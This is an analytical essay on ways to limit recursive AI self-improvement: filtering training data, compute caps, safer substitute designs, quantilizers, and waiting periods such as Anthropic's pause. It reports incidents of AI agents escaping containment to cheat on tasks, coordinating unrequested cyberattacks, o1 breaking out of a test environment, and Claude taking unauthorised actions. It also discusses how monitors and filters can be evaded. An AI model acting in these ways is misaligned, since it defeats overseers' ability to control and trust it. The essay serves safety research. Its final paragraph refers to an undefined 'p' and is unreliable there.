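Filtering also seems to work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. For their largest models, this slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute.

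But the knowledge can return quickly under a different test. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much medical text a filtered model needs before it predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does. Models with about a billion weights needed 100,000 tokens after filtering alone, and 150,000 after filtering followed by unlearning. A third method interrupted pretraining every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. This raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as much as for filtering alone, but still only about a ten-thousandth of the text used in pretraining.

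These results look much weaker than those of *Deep Ignorance*, where 300 million tokens did not restore the missing knowledge. The difference is probably due partly to the tests. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, without learning the facts that an exam requires.

Glarou and Jaggi also measured how much filtering harmed neighbouring subjects. It raised the billion-weight model's loss, a measure of error, by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and 0.03 on general ones. The increase for biology, the closest neighbour, was about a third of the increase for medicine, the target. The closest neighbours of AI research are programming, statistics and mathematics, which customers want far more than they want machine learning.

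### Why biology may be the easier case

All three experiments removed knowledge of biology or medicine, and there are several reasons to expect less success with AI research. One is that a model doesn't need to remember what it can look up. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding one of the better unlearning methods prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and lookup together. An agent that does AI research can usually read papers on the web, and inside an AI company it works in a codebase that shows how to train a frontier model.

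Teaching material is also easier to find for machine learning than for dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much in absolute terms; each of their attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. They expect the shortage of good data on dangerous biology to be the bigger obstacle, and note that their dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. Machine learning has no such shortage, because researchers publish papers, courses and working code for free. A model trained without this material could download it, write its own exercises, and use self-training to get around the filter.

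Filtering may also fail to prevent a model from becoming skilled at AI research. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. AI research requires some precise knowledge, such as the details of a training method, but it also requires the ability to design an experiment and notice when a result is wrong, which a model can learn from any science. A model that is strong in mathematics might also work out parts of machine learning for itself, since the basic method of training a network is an application of calculus.

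The approach is still worth testing. A developer could train two models on the same amount of text, one without any documents on machine learning, and compare them on ordinary programming and on Anthropic's task of speeding up a training program. If the filtered model did nearly as well on the first and much worse on the second, AI research would be easier to separate from ordinary programming than it looks. Giving both models a machine learning textbook and repeating the test would show how much of the difference remains.

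### Compute as an inventory

Compute looks most like a chemical stock, because people can count it and no one can train a model without it. But a cap of 10²⁶ operations on any training run would limit capability less over time, as better algorithms and data let a company get more capability out of the same number of operations. A limit of one tonne of chlorine on any site doesn't weaken in this way, because the chlorine stays equally poisonous.

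Engineers allow for this by counting effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In Brown's example, if a model needs 100 units of compute and researchers find a fourfold improvement, 25 units will train the same model, or 100 units will train one that would previously have needed 400.

Ho and colleagues estimated how fast this efficiency grows. They first looked at families of models trained with the same methods and measured how much capability rises with compute alone. They then took the part of the yearly rise at the frontier that extra compute could not explain, and converted it into the compute that would have had the same effect. The result was a factor of about six per year. If a cap stays at C operations, then after t years it allows effective compute of

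C × 6^t

A cap of 10²⁶ operations is therefore equivalent to 6 × 10²⁶ operations with the original algorithms after one year, and 3.6 × 10²⁷ after two. To keep effective compute constant, a regulator would have to divide the cap by six every year, to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two.

The factor of six is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from 1 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the core learning algorithms have improved by only about 30% a year since 2018, apart from the invention of the Transformer, the network design that language models now use.

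| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a cap of 10²⁶ allows after two years | Cap needed after two years to hold effective compute at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 50 times | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10²² |

The 30% figure leaves out other sources of progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better data as well as better algorithms, and a company under a cap would use both. Ho and colleagues' central estimate implies that capability would still have risen by about 0.3 of their units a year with training compute held fixed, compared with 0.55 for the actual frontier. On those figures, a constant cap would have slowed progress by a little under half.

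Recent disclosures support the view that fixed caps go out of date. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic revealed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic had described 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Since June it has recommended 10²⁵ instead, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These thresholds determine which models the rules cover and do not forbid larger ones, but a cap would go out of date in the same way. With a sixfold improvement each year, lowering the limit tenfold offsets only about 15 months of progress.

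On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that, because the disclosure says "most", Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10²⁶. If so, a cap at that level might still hold back the strongest models for a while.

Self-improvement also affects how fast the cap must fall. Brown expects Claude to discover efficiency gains "entirely by itself", at an increasing pace. If the pace doubled, a year would bring two successive sixfold gains, and the cap would have to shrink 36-fold. The pace may already have changed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the error of OpenAI's models at predicting text, on a logarithmic scale, has fallen about seven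 times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. This doesn't show that efficiency is growing seven times faster, because other measures of capability have not accelerated as much and OpenAI may also have used more compute. But since the pace could change, a regulator couldn't safely fix the schedule years in advance.

A limit on prediction error itself would not need a schedule, because a more efficient method would reach the limit with fewer operations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on such limits and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that pretraining error does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had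 almost the same pretraining error, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

A cap on each training run also leaves out the compute that companies use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, favours restricting that compute, and uses an equation in which progress in algorithms is proportional to

L^0.55 × R^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and R is research compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research from 66% to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. This is minimization with little loss of useful work. With total compute and labour unchanged, the equation predicts that progress would fall to about 58% of its former pace. A 2.7-fold increase in research labour would cancel the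 reduction, and AI agents might supply it, unless the cap also covered the compute that those agents run on.

Total spending on computing is also growing. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on it between July and September 2026, and Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that this spending is growing fourfold each year. At that rate, a company could cut research from 66% to 20% of its computing budget and, within a year, still be spending more on research than before the cut.

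### Applying the engineers' tests

An inherent limit must be permanent, bound the worst case, and be safer than a named alternative. Here, the alternative is the same system with nothing removed.

Restricting access to weights and training code fails the first two tests. An administrator can restore access without changing the model, and an agent that gets past the barrier has everything it would have had without one. Limits on memory fail in the same way where the agent can write to storage. Both restrictions still make the system safer while they hold.

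Filtering machine learning out of pretraining comes closer to leaving an AI too little to improve itself with, because the finished model has no switch that restores the knowledge. But fine-tuning may restore it for a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining, and a textbook may be enough. If every safeguard failed, the model would have to study first, which would delay self-improvement without limiting how far it could go. Filtering can also make AI less safe, because a model that knows no machine learning cannot help with research on supervising AI. The agents that did so well in Anthropic's supervision experiment needed that knowledge.

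A limit on compute is inherent only if the extra chips don't exist. If a company owns fewer chips, a failure of its rules can't give it more overnight, and the worst case at any moment is what those chips can do with the best algorithms available. That worst case becomes more severe as algorithms improve. If the company owns the chips but promises to use them for customers, the limit is procedural, and the worst case is that all of them are used for self-improvement. Kaplan also warns that limiting pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment risks.

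Removing general coding skill does best on the first two tests if the developer never trains the model to code and the model cannot easily learn to. A model that cannot write or understand programs could hardly rewrite its scaffold or build a successor. It would also be useless for most of what companies now pay for, so for them it would not be a safer version of the same product.

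## Can substitution replace self-improving AI with a safer kind of system?

Substitution would mean doing the same work with a different kind of AI system that lacks whatever makes self-improvement dangerous. Researchers have proposed several such systems, but they designed most of them to avoid a different hazard, an AI agent that pursues goals its makers never intended. A design can remove that hazard without limiting self-improvement, just as a non-flammable solvent can still be poisonous.

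The forum post *Safe AIs through engineering principles* proposes the simplest substitution, which is to build AIs "so limited that they are inherently safe". It compares them to tiny robots that could not copy themselves because they have too little memory to hold their own blueprints. A reply objects that such an AI would be less useful in proportion to its limits. More elaborate proposals try to keep most of the usefulness.

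### AI that does not rewrite itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed two proposals on the website Arbital. One of them, *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, describes a powerful AI that runs on algorithms people understand and does not extensively modify itself. Its power might come from a very large cluster of computers instead. Its builders could monitor its reasoning because the design would stay the one they knew. They would give up any capability that self-modification might have added, and nobody knows how much that is.

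This design rules out changes to the system's own algorithms, including most scaffold editing, but it allows much self-training. In a discussion on the page, Yudkowsky says that ordinary training doesn't count as self-modification in his sense, because people still understand the algorithm while the weights change. Another commenter imagines an agent that keeps finding better features of its data and training itself on them, perhaps until it reaches human-level ability. It is unclear from the definition whether that agent would qualify.

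The larger gap in a ban on self-modification is that AI systems could still do research on their successors. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replies to Yudkowsky that he sees "no meaningful distinction" between self-modification and AI systems designing other AI systems. Events have supported him, since such a ban would not affect most of Anthropic's automated research.

The two also disagree about why AI-designed AI would be dangerous. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to help with making AI more capable and "not at all" with controlling it. He cites Eurisko, a program that achieved some self-improvement but left every control problem to its programmer, Douglas Lenat. Christiano expects AI systems to help with both, though he grants that gains in capability are easier to confirm by experiment than gains in safety. The agents' success in Anthropic's supervision experiment counts against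 Yudkowsky's prediction that AI systems won't help with control at all.

Yudkowsky also warns that an AI designed not to improve itself might do so anyway. People can't rewrite their brains, but they built calculators to do arithmetic differently. An AI that can't edit its own code might likewise write a separate program to do some of its thinking. To prevent this, the builders would have to watch constantly for such programs, so the design would depend on an add-on safeguard.

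His other proposal limits what the AI is trying to do. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* (artificial general intelligence) describes a system that carries out orders of limited scope, each of which it can finish with bounded effort. Such a system has no standing reason to become as powerful as possible, but Yudkowsky says explicitly that it would not automatically refrain from self-improvement. It could still improve itself by any of the three routes, and an order to train a better model would be an order to self-improve.

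Builders could try to give the system only the abilities its tasks require. This is hard because, as Yudkowsky points out in *Limited AGI* (2017), a general system has no separate modules for thinking about cars and thinking about planes that someone could weaken individually. Christiano objects that if people must make every medium-term decision, and need advice from other AI systems to do so, those systems will need human decisions too, and the human effort could grow exponentially.

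### Specialised tools and services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from the assumption that recursive self-improvement has already arrived. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposes to use it to make safer systems. He writes the improvement step as an operation:

Improve(AI doing the work, AI to be improved, measure of success) → new AI

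Drexler proposes judging a new AI by how small it is instead of by its intelligence, the usual measure, provided it can still learn anything a suitable curriculum teaches. Size here means minimum description length (MDL), a measure of how compactly something can be specified. The process should discard knowledge that takes up space and is easy to teach later. Vocabulary is an example, because nobody can deduce Chinese words from general principles, so storing them takes space, yet infants learn languages well without starting with any words. Plans for acting in the outside world should also disappear, since they contain many specific facts that a general learner doesn't need.

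Developers would then teach copies of this nearly empty learner one subject each, recording everything they put in. A second round of distillation could remove a specialist's ability to learn, and restarting it from the same saved state for every task would stop it from accumulating knowledge. Finally, developers would connect specialists to handle larger jobs, such as designing an aircraft.

A finished specialist of this kind could not train itself, and a fixed interface that accepts only engineering specifications would give it little chance to edit its scaffold. But by Drexler's criteria, the compact learner at the start of the process must be capable of open-ended recursive improvement. The proposal also does not prevent research on successor systems, because a developer could teach one specialist to design networks and another to design chips. Drexler acknowledges that people could combine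 safe specialists into a system with "effectively unconstrained" capabilities.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, extends this idea to the whole AI industry in a model he calls Comprehensive AI Services. Each AI system provides a bounded service, such as translation, and some services develop new ones. A translation system needs broad knowledge of the world but not the ability to develop AI. Drexler argues that self-modifying agents would add little value because stable systems can build other stable systems.

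In his design, no single system improves itself, but the network of systems still does. Suppose one service designs training methods, another writes software for experiments, and each improves the other but not itself. If one unit of improvement in the first produces 1.2 units in the second, and each unit in the second produces one unit in the first, every trip around the loop multiplies the improvement by 1.2. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve already provides one such service when it speeds up the training of AI models.

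Drexler does not present this as a limit on growth. He expects basic AI research to become fast and recursive with relatively little human guidance, and wants people to concentrate on the applications. Dividing the work this way gives people more places to inspect and interrupt it, but doesn't reduce how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

### An AI that predicts and explains

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, described incidents in which agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated on cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He wants to replace such agents with a system that has no goals, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that explain the data, and its inference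 machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer is true.

The system would learn from a fixed set of data and receive no reward for what happens in the world. It would start afresh with each question, so the same question would always get the same answer. An agent, by contrast, usually carries its goals and its knowledge of its situation from one step to the next.

In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build the system with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Canada and Germany have jointly committed up to $300 million to LawZero, according to PR Newswire's *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺*. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published LawZero's main result so far, a formal argument for the predictor's safety, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026).

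Their training data would separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. They then sort all the predictors that training might produce into bands, according to how far each one's answers are from the ideal. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most

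C × R

For illustration, if one predictor in a million is dangerous and training can multiply that share by up to 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R, the initial share, is small because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that C, the multiplier, is small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world. Both claims still need testing, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the team has proposed experiments to do so. The paper also specifies what the data-labelling step must achieve, but does not give a finished method.

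The argument concerns hidden goals, but the design also limits self-improvement. The predictor cannot edit its scaffold, because separate code that people can audit decides when to call it and takes any actions. The design only partly prevents self-training. The results of the predictor's answers must not influence the current training run, but they may enter the data for a later one. The 2025 plan also relies heavily on artificial data, and a better system could presumably generate better data.

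Bengio and colleagues' 2025 plan deliberately allows research on successor systems, since one of its three main uses is to help build superintelligent AI more safely. They also describe a way to choose experiments without an agent. The system samples the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories, and people carry them out. A good predictor could therefore help decide what to try next, a task at which present-day agents are weak.

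Tadepalli's equation for progress in algorithms gives a rough idea of the effect. If a predictor's advice let a company learn as much from half as many experiments, that would amount to doubling its research compute, and progress would be about 37% faster. The predictor would not need goals, memory or access to the company's code for this.

A programmer could also easily turn the predictor into an agent using ordinary software, without retraining anything. Bengio and colleagues describe doing this by feeding the predictor's answers and new observations back into the next question. LawZero itself is now researching agentic extensions, which its safety argument does not cover.

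### Small models in visible scaffolds

Christiano has suggested a substitution that companies could make gradually. For any level of capability, he would prefer a smaller language model in a better scaffold to a larger model that does more of the work internally. The scaffold breaks a job into steps and passes written messages between them, so people can read much of what the system is doing. A smaller model is also less likely to be able to scheme secretly, and the developer has less to gain from rewarding final results regardless of how the system reached them.

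These are good reasons to expect easier supervision. But the comparison assumes equal capability, including at AI research. If the small model and its scaffold can do as much research as the large model, they can contribute as much to a successor, so by this measure the hazard is just as large.

Substitution moves some of a system's abilities from the weights into software, which makes scaffold editing, the fastest route to self-improvement, more important. But a person can read a change to the scaffold far more easily than a change to billions of weights, so a reviewer has a better chance of catching it. The messages a model writes may still mislead the reviewer, because the model does much of its reasoning without writing it down.

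Using a small model doesn't limit the worst case either, because anyone with access to a larger model can put it into the same scaffold. Even if the scaffold needed some adjustment, this could produce a much stronger system within days.

### Will people turn tools into agents?

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues that substitutes of this kind will not last. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* defines a tool as an AI that only provides information and an agent as one that also acts. His economic argument is that people become the bottleneck, as in high-speed trading. As AI gets faster, owners gain more by taking people out of the process.

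Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A network can learn more from the same amount of data if it chooses which examples to study, and it can answer better if it chooses how long to compute. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. He adds a simple proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

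*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might itself recommend being made into an agent. If asked for the best plan using its owner's resources, it could answer that the owner should let it act, since it is one of those resources. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training for harder tasks produces agent-like behaviour whether or not developers want it. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of a test environment to fix a faulty test.

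Drexler answers that customers want services, and that a set of bounded services can include agents for bounded tasks. Branwen's proof doesn't contradict this, because it doesn't establish how much better the best agent would be. If a tool does 98% as well at lower cost and with less danger, many buyers should prefer it. And much of a modern agent's ability comes from pretraining on fixed text, which involves no action in the world.

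Bengio's method of choosing experiments answers part of the argument about intelligence, since it selects informative data without giving the system a goal in the world. Many of Branwen's examples don't require such a goal either. For instance, a network can choose which part of an image to examine without having any goal outside the computation.

Branwen's list of useful actions includes choosing training data, setting learning rates and designing new networks. A system could do all of these without goals in the outside world, but they are all ways of improving an AI. If he is right that they bring large gains in performance, a substitute that gives them up to limit self-improvement will be at a disadvantage.

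Most of the studies he cites are from 2015 to 2021 and test components, such as a method for choosing examples, rather than complete systems. They show that such components often help, but they don't compare a team of people using an excellent predictor with a general agent on a whole research project. Anthropic's supervision experiment compared agents with two human researchers, not with researchers advised by a specialised system. Giving all three groups the same problem, time and compute would show how much performance a developer loses by choosing the specialised system.

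Companies have so far behaved as Branwen predicted. They took text-prediction models, trained them further with rewards and connected them to software tools. Drexler may be right that bounded services could provide most of what customers want, but developers have still found general agents worth building.

### When the replacement has its own hazard

Chemists call it regrettable substitution when the replacement for a harmful substance turns out to be harmful too. For example, manufacturers replaced bisphenol A in plastics with bisphenol S, a close relative that also interferes with hormones. This usually happens because people check whether the replacement contains the old substance rather than whether it causes harm in the same way, or because they check for only one hazard. People could make both mistakes with the AI substitutes. A system that fits the description "not an agent" or "does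 not modify itself" can still help to build its successor, so neither description is enough to limit self-improvement.

| Substitute | How someone could undo it | Hazard it may bring |
|---|---|---|
| Known-algorithm AI | Let it edit its own code | Programs it writes to get around its own limits |
| Task-limited AI | Order it to build a better AI | Great power for whoever gives the orders |
| Distilled specialists | Combine them or release the general learner | A compact, capable learner that is easy to copy |
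| AI services | Let them improve each other unsupervised | Behaviour that tests of single services miss |
| Scientist AI | Feed its answers into its next question | Reliable answers for people with harmful aims |
| Small model in a scaffold | Insert a larger model | Capability that spreads as ordinary software |

Yudkowsky himself describes the problem of power as a moral hazard that continues for as long as people use a task-limited AI. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and the behaviour of interacting predictors from their safety argument. A more accurate predictor would be more useful to someone planning an attack, unless its guardrail blocked the answer.

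Drexler's distilled learner may be the most regrettable of these substitutes. To make specialists that cannot improve themselves, a developer would first produce the smallest available system that can. Its small size would make it easier to steal and cheaper to store, and a thief could skip the careful teaching meant to keep it narrow.

Substitution is more likely to work when the job doesn't involve building AI. A laboratory that needs the shapes of proteins can use a network that predicts only those, and Bengio and colleagues note that such narrow systems have already advanced biology and drug discovery. Such a network cannot edit software, write training problems for a language model or do research on its successor. Someone would have to build a different system to add those abilities, so for that laboratory the network is an inherently safer replacement for a general agent. An AI company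 that wants help with AI research has no equivalent option, because any system that does that job well contributes to a successor.

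## Can moderation keep self-improvement slow and mild?

Where no safer substitute exists, as in AI research, a company can still try to run its system under milder conditions. Some of these conditions are more secure than others. In a chemical plant, a dilute acid stays dilute until someone concentrates it, but a refrigerated tank stays cold only while the refrigerator works. In AI, milder conditions could mean less extreme choices within each step of improvement, or steps that are smaller and further apart.

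### Choosing a good action instead of the best

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented the quantilizer, a design for cases where the goal that people write down leaves out something they care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. An agent that searches every possible action for the highest score may well find one that makes money but also crashes the market.

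A quantilizer starts from a base, a description of how often an ordinary actor, such as a human trader, would take each action. It ranks these actions by expected score and keeps the best fraction, q. It then picks one of those at random, weighted by how often the actor would choose it. If q is 0.01, the quantilizer acts as the trader does on the trader's best 1% of occasions.

The actions it keeps made up a fraction q of ordinary behaviour and now make up all of its own, so each becomes 1/q times as common. No action can become more common than that. It follows that

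expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

Suppose an ordinary action has a 0.0001 chance of causing a disaster. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most 100 × 0.0001, or 0.01. It reaches that figure only if every disastrous action is also among the top 1% by score. If harm is unrelated to score, the chance stays at 0.0001. The bound holds for any kind of harm, so the designers don't need to foresee what the disaster might be. But they must choose q, and a smaller q brings better results with less protection. When q is 0.0001, the bound is 1, so it offers no protection.

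Nobody can rank every possible action, but a program can approximate the ranking by drawing 100 actions from a model of ordinary behaviour and carrying out the one with the best score. The chance that this action is disastrous can't exceed the chance that at least one of the 100 is, which is again at most 0.01.

The bound applies to a single decision. A system that makes a hundred independent decisions, each with a 0.01 chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of causing at least one. The bound also depends on how safe the base is, and nobody knows how often ordinary AI research would lead to a disaster.

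Engineers at an AI company build stronger models as part of their normal work. A quantilizer that uses their behaviour as its base distribution will do the same, and better than most of them. It is unlikely to choose a bizarre and dangerous plan that no engineer would consider, but that does not limit self-improvement.

### The bound after several generations

The protection also weakens if each generation serves as the base for the next. A successor that picks from the best 1% of its predecessor's actions can make any of them 100 times as common again. After n generations, the factor is

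(1/q)^n

The table assumes that q is 0.01, the original chance of disaster is 0.0001, and every generation ranks actions the same way.

| Generation | Part of the original behaviour it picks from | Largest increase in harm | Bound on the chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best 1 in 100 | 100 times | 0.01 |
| 2 | Best 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 times | 1 |
| 3 | Best 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 times | None below 1 |

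By the second generation, the bound no longer rules anything out. AI developers already do something similar when they have a model produce many answers, train it on the best ones and repeat. Many mild rounds of selection can have an extreme combined effect. The real situation may be worse than the table shows, because a retrained network can also do things its predecessor never did.

A developer could prevent the multiplication by returning to the original human base in every generation. The factor would then stay at 100, but each successor would choose from the same actions as the last and could improve only by ranking them better. The developer could instead spread a total factor of 100 over all the generations, which would require fixing the number of generations in advance. With three generations, each would have to pick from the best 21.5% of its predecessor's actions, and with ten,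 from the best 63%. Both options keep the bound by giving up most of the compounding that makes self-improvement powerful.

### Goals with a stopping point

An agent can also be moderate by stopping when a result is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. If its task is to make a training program four times as fast, a satisficer can stop at fourfold, while a maximiser would keep going towards the 52-fold speedup that Claude Mythos Preview reached. But a satisficer may take any route to its target, including building a far more powerful successor and handing it the job. A quantilizer would rarely build such a successor if ordinary engineers rarely did.

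Goals of limited scope, such as those of Yudkowsky's task-directed systems, have a related weakness. An agent that tries to make certain it has finished can always find more to check and more computing power to check it with. People can also give it another task as soon as it stops. Both approaches work only while the agent keeps its original goal.

### Small changes, each tested

Bas Steunebrink, Kristinn Thórisson and Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), moderate the size of the steps instead. In earlier theories, an agent would prove that a rewrite of itself was beneficial before making it. Their proposed system would make many small, reversible additions to itself and rate each one as experience accumulates. Its teachers would guide its growth by controlling what it experiences. Members of the group had earlier called this kind of approach bounded recursive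 self-improvement.

Small steps make mistakes easier to trace and undo, especially if each change must pass a test before the next one begins. But limiting the size of each step does little to limit the total. If every change makes a system 1% more capable, a hundred changes make it 2.7 times as capable and a thousand make it about 21,000 times as capable. The length of the test matters just as much. A one-day test after each change allows 365 changes a year, which make the system 38 times as capable. A two-week test allows 26, which make it about 30% more capable. The longer test slows the growth but doesn't cap it. The total would level off only if the steps shrank fast enough, as they do when the gain is below 1.

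Testing each version only against the previous one can also miss slow damage. Suppose the test detects only drops in reliability of 1% or more, and each change reduces reliability by 0.5%. Every change passes, but after 100 changes the system has lost 39% of its reliability. The testers would notice the loss if they also compared each version with the original.

A company could exploit the same weakness by splitting a large advance into small ones. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period that accounts for this. The wait applies as soon as any version of a model is substantially more capable than the last model that completed its wait, no matter how many small steps came between them.

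Such a rule needs a reliable measure of capability, because a short edit to a program can have a large effect. One candidate is prediction error, or perplexity, and OpenAI's Pachocki would base shared limits on it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea as one component of a larger scheme but warn that developers could game it. They note that an extremely capable model could do without the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text worse and so look weaker than it is.

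### Anthropic's limits on its own pace

Anthropic recently tried moderation in its own training. In September 2026 it disclosed that it had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company used the pause to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which it runs its models. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

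Later that month the company's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called for legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. For perhaps the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones.

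Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capabilities research. Amodei describes this as an experiment. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

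The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. A commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that the company was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle.

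### How much time these limits gain

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that this estimate is probably slightly too low. Both assessments can be right, since six weeks can take away much of a company's lead without greatly slowing AI research.

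The estimate comes from the group's modelling of AI progress. In the group's forecasting model, as *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes it, computing power grows by about 180% a year on a fixed schedule, and AI systems steadily get better at judging which experiments are worthwhile. A lab that delays one pretraining run still has its chips, researchers and existing models. For illustration, if the next model would make research 6% faster, getting it 42 days late would lose about two and a half days of progress. Researchers also keep finding better training methods during the delay, and the delayed run can use all of them. annawang calls this an algorithmic overhang.

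A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to every new model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. They explain that the delay is short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

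| Limit | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait after each new model | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research | Lifland |
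| Capping capabilities research at 15% of compute | About a year for the intelligence explosion | Dean and Larsen |

These estimates come from the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence. When ronbodkin changed one assumption about how quickly AI gets better at judging whether a result has real value, the forecast for AI that outperforms top experts moved from June 2027 to February 2029, a far larger change than any waiting period in the table produces. The ranking of the measures is more believable than the number of days estimated for each, because the ranking follows from how much of the research each measure interrupts.

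In September, Amodei hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two. A 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year by Gould and Bostock's estimate, and Anthropic's 14-day wait about a tenth. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants to stop the car, whereas he first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h and now thinks the proposal is closer to 85.

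A simple equation describes what a wait does to the growth itself. Suppose AI does all the research, and the speed of progress depends on the models that existed one waiting period ago:

dA/dt = c × A(t − w)

Here A is capability, t is time, w is the length of the wait and c sets the pace. If capability would double every three months without a wait, the steady growth is as follows.

| Wait | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
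|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 16-fold | 256-fold |
| 14 days | 3.3 months | 12-fold | 150-fold |
| 60 days | 4.2 months | 7-fold | 54-fold |
| 90 days | 4.7 months | 6-fold | 36-fold |

The wait slows growth but doesn't stop it. It also keeps capability from becoming infinite by a fixed date, which happened by year ten when p was 2. If every improvement has to wait 60 days, progress in any 60-day period depends only on models that existed before the period began, so it stays finite. But Anthropic's wait covers only newly trained models, so a better scaffold around an older model could go into use at once.

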